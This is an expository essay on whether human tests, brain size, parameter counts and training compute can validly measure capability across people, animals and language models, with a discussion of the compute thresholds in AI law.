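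A real chemistry test came close to this pattern. Zeinfeld, Strugatski and colleagues, in *Identifying Items on Which Humans and Chatbots Diverge Using Differential Item Functioning*, compared 931 high-school students with an older and a newer version each of ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, running each version 20 times. Across the 22 questions, the students averaged about 71% and the chatbots about 76%, but the results on single questions were often far apart:

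| Question | Students | Chatbots |
|---|---|---|
| 16: concentration of a solution over several steps | 43% | 92% |
| 17: change of mass in an experiment | 48% | 98% |
| 7: particles and solutions shown in diagrams | 97% | 67% |
| 15: volumes of gases | 78% | 37% |

To check whether such gaps remained at equal ability, the researchers fitted this formula to each question:

log odds of a correct answer = b₀ + b₁R + b₂G + b₃RG

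*R* is the number of other questions the test-taker got right, a stand-in for ability, and *G* is 0 for students and 1 for chatbots. If b₂ differs from zero and b₃ does not, one group has the same advantage on the question at every level of ability. If b₃ differs from zero, the size of the advantage changes with ability, and sometimes the advantage switches to the other group. The method flagged ten of the chemistry questions and ten of the 40 questions in the quantitative section of a university entrance exam.

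To check for false alarms, Zeinfeld and colleagues replaced the chatbots with random samples of people 50 times. The regression flagged no questions on the entrance exam. On the chemistry test, it repeatedly flagged three questions, all of which correlated very weakly with the rest of the test. One of the three was among the original ten.

A second method sorts test-takers into bands by their score on the other questions and compares the groups within each band. It also flagged all 20 of these questions, but always in the opposite direction. The researchers found this method much noisier and relied on the regression. But noise is unlikely to reverse all 20, so one of the analyses may have had its labels switched. The raw chemistry scores support the regression. The groups had similar totals, so it seems unlikely that question 17 put the chatbots at a disadvantage.

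Two chemistry experts examined the flagged chemistry questions. They thought the chatbots did well where they could apply formal rules, and poorly where they had to interpret diagrams or subtle wording, or carry out a long calculation. But the experts knew which group each question favoured and did not look at unflagged questions for comparison. The chatbots also received the whole test as a PDF and returned a list of final answers, and that format may have caused some of their trouble.

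### Whether the same questions are hard for both

If a test measured the same thing in the same way in people and models, the questions hardest for people would also be hardest for models. Models might do better on every question, but the order of difficulty would be the same.

Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, estimated the difficulty of questions in six AI benchmarks from the answers of more than 4,000 models per benchmark, and compared these estimates with what they call human-based measures of difficulty. The correlations were mostly weak. The highest was 0.56, between difficulty for models and the length of the answer in a set of competition mathematics problems. The number of reasoning steps correlated with difficulty for models at 0.49 in one mathematics benchmark and −0.08 in another.

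However, most of these measures are only rough guides to what people find hard. Length and school grade are features of a question, and only one benchmark, a set of school science questions, had expert ratings of difficulty. The human-based measures also did not consistently agree with one another. The study is therefore good evidence against using length or grade level to predict what models find hard, but it can't show how well what models find hard matches people's actual success rates.

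Those success rates come from Spain's entrance exams for specialist training in medicine, nursing, psychology and pharmacy. In *Construct Validity of Frontier Large Language Models*, García-Hidalgo and Campos Pavón (2026) gave that year's exams to GPT-5.2 and three Claude 4.5 models, in 12 combinations of model, reasoning effort and prompt. Across the 828 questions with complete data, the share of human candidates who answered a question correctly correlated at 0.40 with the share of the 12 combinations that did.

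A low correlation might only mean that the exams were too easy for the models. All 12 combinations answered the same 81% of questions correctly, so those questions can't show which ones the models found harder. García-Hidalgo and Campos Pavón simulated the result they would expect if people and models shared a single scale of ability and the models were further along it. The simulation gave a correlation of 0.63, with a range of 0.59 to 0.66, so the exams' easiness probably explains only part of the mismatch. This result depends on the simulation's assumptions and on models from only two companies, with each combination taking the exams once.

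If models made the same mistakes as people, they should often have picked the wrong option that was most popular with human candidates. The models picked it about as often as one would expect from how plausible the options were. Questions with images were harder for the models than other questions, even when they received the images.

Other studies have found more agreement. *Aligning LLM-Simulated and Human Examinees for Psychometric Calibration* (2026) summarises research that uses language models' answers to estimate how hard a test will be for students. The models can preserve much of the human order of difficulty, but the match varies widely between subjects and tests. Ten models made 1,031 questions from a national exam in Brazil look easier than they were for students. This alone does not show that invariance is violated, because the same result would appear if the models were more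 able.

If a person solves a problem that defeats 90% of people, we can usually expect them to solve one that 90% of people can do. These studies show that the same inference about a model is unsafe, because with a correlation around 0.4 it will fail much more often.

Question difficulty is more consistent among models than between models and people. Kordi and colleagues tested newer Qwen3 models that they had not used to estimate difficulty, and accuracy fell steadily from the easiest group of questions to the hardest. A difficulty scale can therefore work well for models but be inaccurate when it includes people.

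### Questionnaires written for people

Researchers have checked for invariance more often in personality questionnaires than in ability tests. Many early studies only compared average scores, which, as Peereboom, Schwabe and Kleinberg (2024) point out, assumes that models have the traits and that tools designed for people can measure them. Comparing averages would also make a model that agrees a little with every statement look like an ordinary person. "Agree a little" scores 4 out of 5 on "I am outgoing" but 2 on "I am quiet", which is scored in reverse. The average is 3, and human averages on one standard questionnaire run from 2.89 to 3.66.

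*An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) describes a 2023 study by Dorner and colleagues that found this habit in three language models. The models' answers also lacked the five groups of related items that appear in human data and correspond to traits such as extraversion. The human factor model fitted badly even where the items in a scale correlated well with each other, the usual sign of a reliable scale. *Fingerprinting LLMs through Survey Item Factor Correlation* (2025) reports that none of six models reproduced the four styles in a humour questionnaire, although subsamples of people agreed closely with each other.

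Sühr and colleagues give the example of the statement "I am someone who is inventive, finds clever ways to do things". In 470 people, its loading on open-mindedness was 0.60, so the trait accounted for about 36% of the variation in their answers (0.60² = 0.36). In 100 runs of a 2023 version of GPT-4, the loading was 0.25, or about 6% of the variation. But the human answers varied because people differ, while GPT-4's varied only because a model picks its words partly at random. On 18 of the 60 statements, it gave the same answer every time. Asking one person the same questions 100 times might not reproduce the human factors either. Sühr and colleagues add that studies using other sources of variation, such as instructing a model to play different characters, also did not find invariance.

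Comparing models with each other avoids this difficulty. *The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses* (2026) did this with more than 40 human questionnaires. The main dimension along which the models differed correlated strongly (|r| = 0.91) with their scores on a questionnaire about giving socially desirable answers. A model's score on another questionnaire may therefore partly reflect its tendency to give such answers, rather than the trait the questionnaire was written to measure.

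Models sometimes reproduce the structure of human answers. In *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026), language models stood in for people in workplace surveys, and their answers to a questionnaire on work performance had a factor structure much like the human one. On a questionnaire about engagement at work, the average match was 0.859, where 1 would be perfect, but shuffled answers averaged 0.764, and ten models with respectable scores did no better than chance. In *Tracing Psychometric Inference in Large Language Models*, models were given 272 real people's answers to one questionnaire and predicted the same people's answers to six others. The predictions reproduced the human correlations between questionnaires but exaggerated them. These models had evidently learned how human traits go together, but that does not show that they had the traits.

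There are good reasons not to extend the personality results to ability tests. Some questionnaire items, such as "I like to go to parties", don't apply to a model. *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact* (2026) uses this example and warns against concluding from such items that models have no dispositions. An equation, however, means the same thing whether or not the solver has a body. *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior* (2025) found that models can tell from the wording of an item which trait it measures, so they may answer consistently without having any stable disposition. In an ability test, a model that recognises a question as algebra still has to solve it. A habit of agreeing can distort a whole personality profile, but it has little effect on a problem that requires calculating a number. Showing that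 ability tests lack invariance therefore requires evidence from ability tests, and so far there is much less of it than there is for personality questionnaires.

### The argument against human tests

Sühr and colleagues call it an "ontological error" to infer that an AI system has a human trait from its score on a human test. They want evaluators to develop tests for AI instead.

Sühr and colleagues start from how psychologists make a test. Psychologists write items for a defined population, such as English-speaking adults, try them on a sample, discard those that don't work and estimate loadings from the rest. Scores on intelligence and personality tests get their meaning from this process, but some other scores need less support. If a model fixes 80 of 100 software faults, one can report that result without any theory of an underlying trait. Sühr and colleagues accept this use and consider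 benchmarks valuable for ranking models and tracking progress.

Language models do not belong to the population on which a human test was calibrated. Sühr and colleagues compare testing them to putting a heart-rate monitor on a robot arm, where the monitor may display a number although the robot has no pulse. The comparison suits a trait like anxiety better than an ability like arithmetic, because a model that correctly solves equations it has never seen has done the task being tested. For abilities, the loadings and difficulties may still differ between models and humans, and the chemistry and Spanish exams suggest that they often do.

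Sühr and colleagues argue that the construct might not transfer even if all these numbers matched, because psychologists derived it from creatures with bodies and social lives. If so, invariance is necessary but not sufficient, and showing that a trait is shared also requires evidence from outside the test. For example, people diagnosed with depression should score higher on negative emotion. An AI benchmark that correlates only with other AI benchmarks has weaker support, because they might all mainly reflect how much computation was used in training.

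Misreading a test score can do practical harm. Passing the bar exam suggests that a human lawyer is also competent in ways the exam may never test directly, such as knowing not to invent a precedent. GPT-4's bar exam result attracted wide attention, and Sühr and colleagues worry that such results encourage misplaced trust. They mention three lawyers whom a US judge sanctioned for citing cases that an AI system made up, though that case does not show that an exam score misled anyone.

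These premises show that evaluators should not read a model's score as a measure of the human trait until someone has tested for invariance. They don't show that giving models human tests is useless, so they don't fully support the title's call to stop. Sühr and colleagues themselves say that such comparisons can offer valuable insights. Their alternative, a test made only for AI systems, can't show whether a model is better than people at something unless people take it too, and it would then need the same check for invariance.

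### Predicting useful work without invariance

A company choosing a model for customer support only needs to know whether models with higher test scores handle more cases well, even if the test measures a different trait in models than in people. Suppose that people who score 70% on a test resolve 85% of cases, while models that score 70% resolve 60%. The test is still useful for choosing among people and for choosing among models, as long as the company doesn't treat a model's 70% as equivalent to a person's.

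The evidence on whether human questionnaires predict what models do is mixed. Jung, Lutz and colleagues (2025), in *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?*, found that models' scores on tests of sexism, racism and morality did not match their behaviour in practical tasks. Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, got better results by asking 11 models about their intentions towards one specific action. When the questions and the task were in the same conversation, the answers predicted behaviour about as well as they do in people, while broad personality scores did not. In separate conversations, the answers predicted only some behaviours. Evidence of this kind has to be collected for each use of a test. Jung's negative results concern attitudes, so they don't show whether ability tests predict useful work.

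### Which group a model belongs to

Testing for invariance requires two groups, and it is unclear what should make up the AI group. The Open LLM Leaderboard, a public site for comparing models, listed about 4,500 models, but many were modified versions of a few originals. A study that counts each version as an independent test-taker therefore overstates how many independent test-takers it has. Treating repeated runs of one model as a population has the same problem as the GPT-4 example. The chemistry study did some of both, using 120 sets of answers from only six models.

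The mix of models in a sample can change how hard a question looks. If every newer model answers a question correctly and every older one gets it wrong, a sample with equal numbers of each will score 50%, and the question will look as hard as one that each model gets right half the time. A year later, when 90% of the sample is newer models, the same question will look easy. An item response model can correct for a more able sample, but only if the same questions are hard for old and new models. Human populations also change, but far more slowly.

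Invariance may also fail between models. MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice test, has 1,763 law questions and 303 chemistry questions. On these two subjects alone, a model that gets 80% in law and 50% in chemistry scores about 76% overall, while one that gets 60% in law and 90% in chemistry scores about 64%. Extra training in law would raise a model's total considerably, but Sühr and colleagues think it absurd to call that a gain in general intelligence.

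An evaluator who only wants to compare one model with people doesn't need to define a population of models. Psychometricians sometimes check *person fit*, or whether a test-taker's pattern of right and wrong answers is plausible for someone with that total score. The evaluator can do the same for a model by checking whether any people with the same total missed the same easy questions and solved the same hard ones. If almost none did, the total is a poor guide to what the model can do, even if it is a good guide for people.

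## Brain size, parameter counts and training compute as substitutes for measurement

Researchers can check whether a test works the same way in two groups only if they can test both, and sometimes they can't. Extinct apes can't be tested, and a government may have to decide which AI models need safety checks before anyone has tested them. People then often use a *proxy measure*, an easily obtained quantity that stands in for a measurement of capability. For animals, the usual proxy is brain size, which researchers can estimate from a skull. For AI models, it is the number of parameters or the amount of computation used in training.

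A proxy is valid to the extent that it predicts capability that someone has measured independently. It may do so within one kind of system and fail between kinds. Suppose that capability rises with the logarithm of size:

capability = αₖ + βₖ × log₁₀(size) + error

Here *k* is the kind of system, such as primates or birds, and α and β correspond to the intercept and loading in a test of invariance. If β is 1 for both groups but α is 0 for primates and 2 for birds, a bird will match a primate whose brain is 100 times larger. Researchers can ignore α when they compare primates with each other, because it is the same for all of them, but they need both values of α to compare a primate with a bird. They can find these values only by measuring the capability of primates and birds, which the proxy was supposed to make unnecessary.

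### Brain mass, encephalization and neurons

The largest brains belong to whales and elephants. An African elephant's brain weighs 4.5 to 5 kg, three to four times as much as a person's, according to *The elephant brain in numbers*. Many researchers therefore correct for body size, on the theory that a larger body needs more brain to run it and that only the surplus is available for thinking. The best-known correction is the *encephalization quotient* (EQ), which Harry Jerison popularised in 1973:

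EQ = brain mass / (0.12 × body mass^(2/3))

Both masses are in grams. The denominator is the expected brain mass for a mammal of that body mass, so an EQ of 2 means a brain twice as heavy as expected. For a 70-kg person, the expected brain mass is about 204 g, so a brain of 1,508 g gives an EQ of 7.4. The table repeats the calculation for three other species, using typical body masses.

| | Brain | Body | EQ | Neurons in brain | Neurons in cortex |
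|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 1,508 g | 70 kg | 7.4 | 86 billion | 16 billion |
| Gorilla | about 500 g | 120 kg | 1.7 | about 30 billion | about 9 billion |
| Capuchin monkey | 52 g | 3.5 kg | 1.9 | 3.7 billion | 1.1 billion |
| African elephant | 4,600 g | 5,000 kg | 1.3 | 257 billion | 5.6 billion |

The elephant ranks first by brain mass and the capuchin last. By EQ, humans rank first, the capuchin passes the gorilla, and the elephant drops to last. Herculano-Houzel (2009), in *The Human Brain in Numbers*, treats the capuchin's rank as evidence against EQ, because gorillas do better than capuchins on cognitive tests. Published values put the two species further apart than this table does, but their order is sensitive to body mass. A gorilla that lost 20 kg would overtake the capuchin in EQ with no change in its brain.

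The order also depends on the exponent. When we compare two species the constant 0.12 cancels, and for an exponent *b* we have

gorilla's EQ / capuchin's EQ = 9.6 / 34.3^b

since the gorilla's brain is 9.6 times as heavy and its body 34.3 times. With *b* = 2/3 the ratio is 0.91. With 3/4, which some later researchers preferred, it falls to 0.68, and with 0.6 it rises to 1.15 and the gorilla wins. Willemet (2013), in *Reconsidering the evolution of brain, cognition, and behavior in birds and mammals*, argues that no exponent is right for all mammals, because brain and body are related differently in each group. A single line through monkeys, apes and insect-eating mammals such as shrews makes the largest-brained apes and monkeys look short of brain and the smallest-brained insect-eaters look well supplied.

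Corrections for body size have other weaknesses. *Whatever you want* reports that body size accounts for more than 90% of the variation in brain size among primates, so a relative measure depends on the small remainder, where measurement error matters most. *Why big brains?* adds that a high or low EQ may only reflect a recent change in body size, since carnivores' brain size seems to have evolved more slowly than their body size. The choice of correction can also affect a study's conclusions. Early studies linked the evolution of primate cognition to finding food, and later ones to social life. Deaner, Nunn and van Schaik (2000), in *Comparative Tests of Primate Cognition*, point out that the two sets of studies also scaled brain structures differently, and they found that different scaling methods gave different results.

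Herculano-Houzel prefers to count neurons, because brains of the same size can contain very different numbers of them. A rodent brain with ten times as many neurons as another is about 35 times as large, because its neurons are also larger, whereas a primate brain with ten times as many is only about 11 times as large. The capybara, a giant rodent, has a heavier brain than the capuchin monkey (75 g against 52 g) but fewer than half as many neurons. Hoofed animals are closer to rodents in this respect. *Cellular scaling rules for the brain of Artiodactyla* reports that gorilla and giraffe cortices have roughly equal mass, but that the gorilla's has about five times as many neurons.

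Using neuron counts still requires deciding which neurons to include. An elephant has three times as many neurons as a person, but nearly all of them are in the cerebellum, which is best known for coordinating movement. Counting only neurons in the cortex ranks people above elephants, but not above every animal. In *Quantitative relationships in the delphinid neocortex* (2014), Mortensen and colleagues estimated that a long-finned pilot whale has about 37 billion neurons in its neocortex, more than twice the human figure in the table. A measure chosen because it ranks people first can't serve as evidence that people are the most capable.

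Neuron counts are on a ratio scale, but this does not mean that capability can be measured on one. Humans have about three times as many neurons as gorillas, and gorillas have about three times as many as baboons. Herculano-Houzel warns against concluding that each step brings the same cognitive advantage. Neurons work in combination, so the effect of adding more might grow with the size of the brain, or appear only beyond some threshold.

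### What brain size predicts

In *Do some taxa have better domain-general cognition than others* (2006), Robert Deaner and colleagues collected nine types of published experiments and used a statistical model to estimate how well each primate genus did overall. Great apes scored clearly higher than the other lineages. In 2007, members of the group compared these scores with eight measures of brain size to find which predicted ability best. According to Grand Valley State University's *Bigger Is Smarter!*, whole brain size and neocortex size both predicted the scores well, while the measures that corrected for body size did not.

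The ability scores came from behaviour, not brains, which is the kind of evidence a proxy needs. But the scores combined experiments from different laboratories, with the contextual variables that worried Macphail, although the 2006 paper argues that these cannot readily explain the pattern. The study also covered only non-human primates, and Deaner warned against taking the result too literally outside them. Men have larger brains than women on average, yet there is no consistent sex difference in IQ, and Deaner found it hard to imagine that elephants and whales are smarter than people.

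MacLean and colleagues (2014) avoided the problem of mixed procedures by giving the same two tasks to 567 animals of 36 species. One was the moved-food task that New Caledonian crows struggled with until they had practised tracking hands. In the other, an animal learned to reach food through the open end of an opaque cylinder, then had to do the same with a transparent one instead of reaching straight for the visible food and hitting the wall. Absolute brain volume was the best predictor of success.

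Researchers disagree about what these tasks measure. *The comparative science of “self-control”* objects that they test one form of inhibition, whereas self-control usually means giving up a small reward now for a better one later. Bastos and Taylor cite a study in which individual dogs' scores on different tests of inhibition did not agree, which would be surprising if the tests measured one ability. The moved-food task also has a floor effect. *Self-control has a social role in primates* reanalysed the data and found that monkeys and apes were the only group to beat chance on it. If the rest were guessing, their scores can't show whether the larger-brained species among them had more self-control.

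In 2016 Benson-Amram and colleagues gave 140 zoo carnivores from 39 species steel mesh boxes with food inside, scaled to the animal's size. Forty-nine animals opened a box, and they got faster with practice, which suggests that most had learned how it worked. Species with larger brains for their body mass did better (p = 0.013). When the researchers removed body mass from the analysis, brain volume no longer reliably predicted success (p = 0.14).

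| Family | Average relative brain size (0 = as expected) | Animals that opened the box |
|---|---|---|
| Bears | 0.20 | 9 of 13 |
| Dogs, wolves and foxes | 0.19 | 6 of 25 |
| Raccoons and coatis | 0.08 | 7 of 13 |
| Weasels, otters and badgers | −0.01 | 8 of 17 |
| Cats | −0.09 | 15 of 52 |
| Hyenas | −0.19 | 2 of 7 |
| Mongooses | −0.42 | 0 of 5 |

Relative brain size predicts success only loosely. Bears and the dog family have almost the same average relative brain size, yet bears succeeded nearly three times as often. When the researchers counted only each animal's first three trials, the effect of relative brain size fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.052). Neuron counts don't explain the bears' success any better. *Dogs Have the Most Neurons, Though Not the Largest Brain* argues that the number of cortical neurons is a major determinant of what a species can do, but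 a brown bear's cortex has only about as many neurons as a cat's.

The carnivore study supports relative brain size as a proxy for capability, while the primate study supports absolute brain size. Someone comparing a capuchin with a gorilla could therefore cite good experimental work for ranking either one higher. The studies may disagree because of their tasks, since a mesh box tests persistence and strength as well as insight, or because carnivores and primates really differ.

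### Evidence from birds and bees

*Ravens, New Caledonian crows and jackdaws parallel great apes in motor self-regulation* reports that all three species did about as well as great apes on the cylinder task. A raven's brain weighs about 14 g and a chimpanzee's well over 300 g, so if absolute brain size predicted inhibition across all animals, ravens should have done far worse. MacLean's group had tested very few birds, so their data were unlikely to show this.

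One explanation is that birds' neurons are small and tightly packed. In 2016 Olkowicz and colleagues counted about 1.2 billion neurons in the raven's pallium, the part of a bird's brain that corresponds roughly to the cortex. A capuchin's cortex has about as many, though the capuchin's brain is nearly four times as heavy. This makes the ravens' success less surprising, but they still have far fewer neurons than the apes they matched. The task may be too easy to separate animals that score near 100%.

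Many parrots have as many pallial neurons as crows, and parrots are good at waiting for a better reward. Yet in *Are parrots poor at motor self-regulation*, four parrot species did much worse than crows on the cylinder task, though they improved with practice. Either neuron number doesn't predict motor self-regulation in parrots, or the task measures it poorly. We can't tell which from this result, because researchers are using neuron number and the task to validate each other.

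A honeybee has just under a million neurons. In *The concepts of 'sameness' and 'difference' in an insect* (2001), Giurfa and colleagues trained bees to fly past a coloured sample at the entrance of a maze and then choose the arm marked with the same colour. The bees then matched striped patterns they had not been trained on, and other bees transferred the rule from smells to colours. Pigeons have some 300 times as many neurons and, in the experiments described earlier, passed a comparable test only after experimenters had adjusted the procedure. The bee results show that an animal can learn to match with very few neurons, but not that bees are as capable as pigeons, since the procedures differed.

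Chittka and Niven (2009) suggest in *Are Bigger Brains Better?* that larger animals may need extra neurons because they have more muscle fibres to control and larger sense organs with more receptors. Much of their additional brain tissue repeats the same circuits to handle finer detail, so a larger brain may give an animal sharper vision without enabling any new kind of reasoning.

Healy and Rowe (2007), in *A critique of comparative studies of brain size*, object to treating the brain as one organ with one function. If a species evolves a better memory for hiding places, the part of the brain involved may grow considerably while the total hardly changes. They also criticise many studies for combining brain measurements of uneven quality from different sources and correlating them with rough proxies for cognition, such as the size of a species' social group. Neither variable in such a study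 measures what the researcher wants to know about. Logan and colleagues (2018) go further in *Beyond brain size*, arguing that both "brain size" and "intelligence" are too coarse to be worth correlating. They recommend studying particular circuits and behaviours within a species first, then working up to comparisons between species.

These objections are strongest for comparisons between distant groups. Within one group, brain size seems to carry some information about capability. *Problem-solving skills are predicted by technical innovations in the wild* found that among passerines, the order that includes songbirds and crows, species with larger brains solved more problems in captivity, whether or not the researchers corrected for body size. Ornithologists had also more often seen the species that solved more problems inventing new ways to get food, so two independent measures of behaviour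 agreed.

### Parameters as a proxy

Size is a better-supported proxy for capability in language models than in animals. Researchers have found that a transformer's errors in predicting text fall smoothly when developers increase its *parameters* (the numbers in the network that training adjusts), training text and computation in the right proportions. Kearns notes that these *scaling laws* originally described prediction of text similar to the model's training text, and that inferring an ability to do useful tasks requires a further step.

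Even for prediction, parameters are only part of the formula. Hoffmann and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, fitted

loss = 1.69 + 406.4 / N^0.34 + 410.7 / D^0.28

where *loss* measures the prediction error, *N* is the number of parameters and *D* the number of tokens of training text. DeepMind's Gopher had 280 billion parameters and trained on 300 billion tokens, which gives a loss of 1.99. Its Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters and trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, which gives 1.94. The smaller model should therefore predict text better, and it also scored higher on MMLU, with 67.5% against Gopher's 60%. Someone who knew only the parameter counts would have ranked them the wrong way round.

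For many newer models, it is unclear which parameters to count. A *mixture-of-experts* model contains many sub-networks, called experts, and sends each token through only a few of them. DeepSeek-V3, released in 2024, has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them for each token. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, released the same year, uses all 405 billion of its parameters for every token.

| | DeepSeek-V3 | Llama 3.1 405B |
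|---|---|---|
| Total parameters | 671 billion | 405 billion |
| Active parameters per token | 37 billion | 405 billion |
| MMLU | 88.5% | 88.6% |
| MATH-500 (competition problems) | 90.2% | 73.8% |

DeepSeek's model has more total parameters than the other model but less than a tenth as many active ones. The total determines how much memory a model needs and limits how much information it can store, while the active count determines how much computation each token takes. The tie on one test and the wide gap on the other could not have been predicted from either count.

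*Less is More* (2025), by Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau of Samsung, describes an extreme case, the Tiny Recursive Model, which has only 7 million parameters in two layers. The model starts with a guess at the answer and a set of numbers that serve as working notes, then runs the same network repeatedly, revising first the notes and then the guess. It scored 44.6% on ARC-AGI-1, compared with 37.0% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 15.8% for DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model with nearly 100,000 times as many parameters. Some large models already scored higher at the time, and the best have since far surpassed it on the harder ARC-AGI-2.

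The small network specialised in ARC puzzles. It trained on them, including the solved examples that come with each test puzzle, in about a thousand altered copies with the colours swapped or the grid turned. It can't read a sentence, and it needs more training before it can attempt a new puzzle. The language models had no comparable preparation, and they could also write essays and computer programs. The result is good evidence that a low parameter count doesn't rule out a high score on a particular test, but it doesn't make the small network generally more capable than R1, just as remembering 100 hiding places doesn't make a nutcracker more capable than a person.

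### Training compute and answering compute

*Training compute* is the number of arithmetic operations that go into training a model. It allows for both parameters and data, so it avoids the mistake about Gopher and Chinchilla. For a transformer a common estimate is

training compute ≈ 6 × N × D

Each active parameter takes part in about two operations per token when the model makes a prediction, a multiplication and an addition, and in about four more during training to calculate how the parameter should change. By this count, training took about 5.0 × 10^23 operations for Gopher and 5.9 × 10^23 for Chinchilla, so the two used nearly the same amount of compute, but Chinchilla's developers used it more effectively.

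Within a family of models that share a design and similar data, more training compute usually brings higher scores, but the relationship is weaker between families. Training DeepSeek-V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens took about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, while training Llama 3.1 405B took about 3.8 × 10^25. DeepSeek-V3 matched or beat Llama on the two tests in the table with less than a tenth of the compute. Architecture also matters, since the transformer that Arora and colleagues tested outscored a Mamba model of similar size trained on the same text.

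The relationship between compute and performance also changes over time. In *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), Ho and colleagues estimated that between 2012 and 2023 the compute needed to reach a given level of text prediction halved about every eight months, with a plausible range of 5 to 14 months. At eight months per halving, a result that once took 10^25 operations would take about 4 × 10^23 three years later. A training compute figure is therefore little use as a measure of capability unless the training date is also known.

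Training compute also leaves out the computation a model uses when it answers. OpenAI's pre-release o3 scored 75.7% on the first ARC test, and 87.5% when it used 172 times as much computation per puzzle. Adding the two kinds of compute together would make the total depend on a model's popularity, because a model trains once but answers as often as people use it. Compute per answer doesn't measure capability either, because a model that needs ten times as many steps to reach the same answer is no more capable, only less efficient.

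Spending per answer is a poor proxy for capability because the price of the same performance falls quickly. In September 2026 the research group Epoch AI estimated, in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has been falling about 13-fold a year. The cost of scoring 75% on a PhD-level science test fell much faster, dropping 750-fold from about 30 cents a question in January 2025 to 0.04 cents less than 18 months later. Better chips, smaller models and competition between sellers can all lower prices, so these figures don't show how much of the fall came from doing less computation. But if capability were judged by spending per question, a 2026 model that matched a 2025 model's score would seem to have almost none of the earlier model's capability.

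### Why parameters and synapses are different units

Comparisons between AI models and brains often set the number of parameters against the number of synapses, the connections between neurons. The human cortex has roughly 150 trillion synapses, a few hundred times as many as DeepSeek-V3 has parameters. This ratio doesn't measure how far the model falls short of a person in capability, and a model with 150 trillion parameters would not necessarily match one.

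A parameter count includes each weight once, however often the network reuses it, while a synapse count includes every connection. An image-recognition network may have a filter of nine weights that detects an edge in a three-by-three patch of pixels. If it applies that filter at every position in an image 100 pixels square, it makes 90,000 connections with nine parameters. An eye and brain need separate synapses for each position. The Tiny Recursive Model likewise reuses one set of weights for many steps of processing, so its count of 7 million parameters understates how much processing it does.

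A synapse is also more complex than a parameter, which is a single number. Its effect depends on timing and on the chemical state of the surrounding tissue, and it can keep changing throughout life, whereas a language model's parameters usually stay fixed after training. Neurons, too, do more than add up their inputs. In *Single cortical neurons as deep artificial neural networks*, Beniaguev, Segev and London (2021) trained networks to imitate a detailed simulation of one cortical neuron, and needed five to eight layers to do so accurately. The layer count doesn't give a conversion rate, because a network may need many layers to copy irregularities that contribute nothing to thought.

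In the formula at the beginning of this section, α, β and the meaning of "size" all differ between brains and language models. Across animals, researchers can at least measure size the same way, by weighing the brain.

### Compute thresholds in law

The European Union's AI Act uses training compute to identify the models that get the closest attention. It presumes that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching that level or learning that the model will reach it. It must then test the model, assess and reduce large-scale risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. The count includes fine-tuning and the generation of artificial training data, but not the computation used to answer users.

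*Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) argues for rules that apply to models trained with more than a set amount of compute. A developer can estimate this amount before training starts, when there is no model to test. Regulators can check the figure against records of chips and electricity, and a developer can't easily train a leading model while keeping it low. Most companies would be exempt because few can afford that much computation. Heim and Koessler recommend using the threshold as a first filter to identify models that need closer examination, and advise against using it to decide what precautions a model needs.

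A filter of this sort can use a much less accurate proxy than a measurement can. It only has to catch most of the models that need examining without catching too many others, and later tests can correct its mistakes. The Act allows for both kinds of error. The developer of a model above the threshold may argue that the model does not pose such risks, and the Commission may designate a model below the threshold on other grounds, including benchmark results and number of users.

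In *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024), Sara Hooker argues that the relationship between compute and risk is too uncertain and changes too quickly for a fixed threshold. The two models from 2024 support that objection. By the estimates above, Llama 3.1 405B used nearly four times the threshold, while DeepSeek-V3 used only a third of it. (Mistakenly using DeepSeek's total parameters instead of the active ones would give 6 × 10^25, which is above the threshold.) As training becomes more efficient, more models with the capabilities that lawmakers had in mind will fall below the threshold. Meanwhile, more models exceed it as budgets grow, so the group above it becomes larger and less distinctive.

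The EU AI Act lets the Commission change the compute threshold as technology changes. The duties for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, and the Act gave the Commission power to enforce them, including by fines, from August 2026. In the United States, a 2023 executive order required developers to report models trained with more than 10^26 operations, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025. California adopted the same figure in a law that took effect in January 2026. The law's heaviest duties apply only to developers that also have annual revenue above $500 million, and a state agency must review the definitions every year.

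## Whether one general ability lies behind the scores

A single quantity such as training compute can stand for general capability only if different abilities rise and fall together. In people they largely do, so someone with a better vocabulary than average is usually also better than average at arithmetic and puzzles. Charles Spearman reported positive correlations among mental tests in 1904, and psychologists have kept finding this pattern, which they call the *positive manifold*. Factor analysis summarises it as a *general factor*, or *g*, a single statistical dimension that accounts for much of the correlation among the tests. Researchers have also found general factors in several animal species and among language models, but they disagree about whether such a factor is evidence of a general ability.

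### How correlations become a general factor

Suppose that an analyst has *p* tests and that every pair of them correlates at *r*, where *r* is not negative. The largest share of the variation in scores that one dimension can account for is then

share = (1 + (p − 1)r) / p

If ten tests all correlate with each other at 0.33, the general factor accounts for about 40% of the variance in scores. *The evolution of general intelligence* (Burkart, Schubiger and van Schaik, 2017) gives this as the typical figure for people. In this simple case, the share depends only on the correlations and the number of tests. A large general factor is therefore another description of strong correlations between tests, and doesn't explain them.

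Burkart and her co-authors distinguish the quantity that *g* estimates from general intelligence in the ordinary sense, which includes reasoning, planning, solving new problems and learning from experience. They accept that the two go together in people because a person's *g* predicts outcomes outside the tests, such as school achievement, job performance and even health, better than separate abilities do.

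A general factor can arise without a single underlying ability. In a 2006 model by van der Maas and colleagues, a child's mental processes start out independent and then help each other develop. A good memory might make it easier to learn words, and a larger vocabulary might make it easier to reason. By adulthood, scores on all the tests would correlate as a result.

### Differences within a group and between groups

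Factor analysis uses only the differences among test-takers, so it would miss a general ability that everyone in the group had to exactly the same degree. *General intelligence disentangled via a generality metric for natural and artificial intelligence* makes the related point that *g* describes a population and does not measure how general any one member's abilities are. Someone slightly below average at everything has a low *g* but may have as broad a range of abilities as anyone else.

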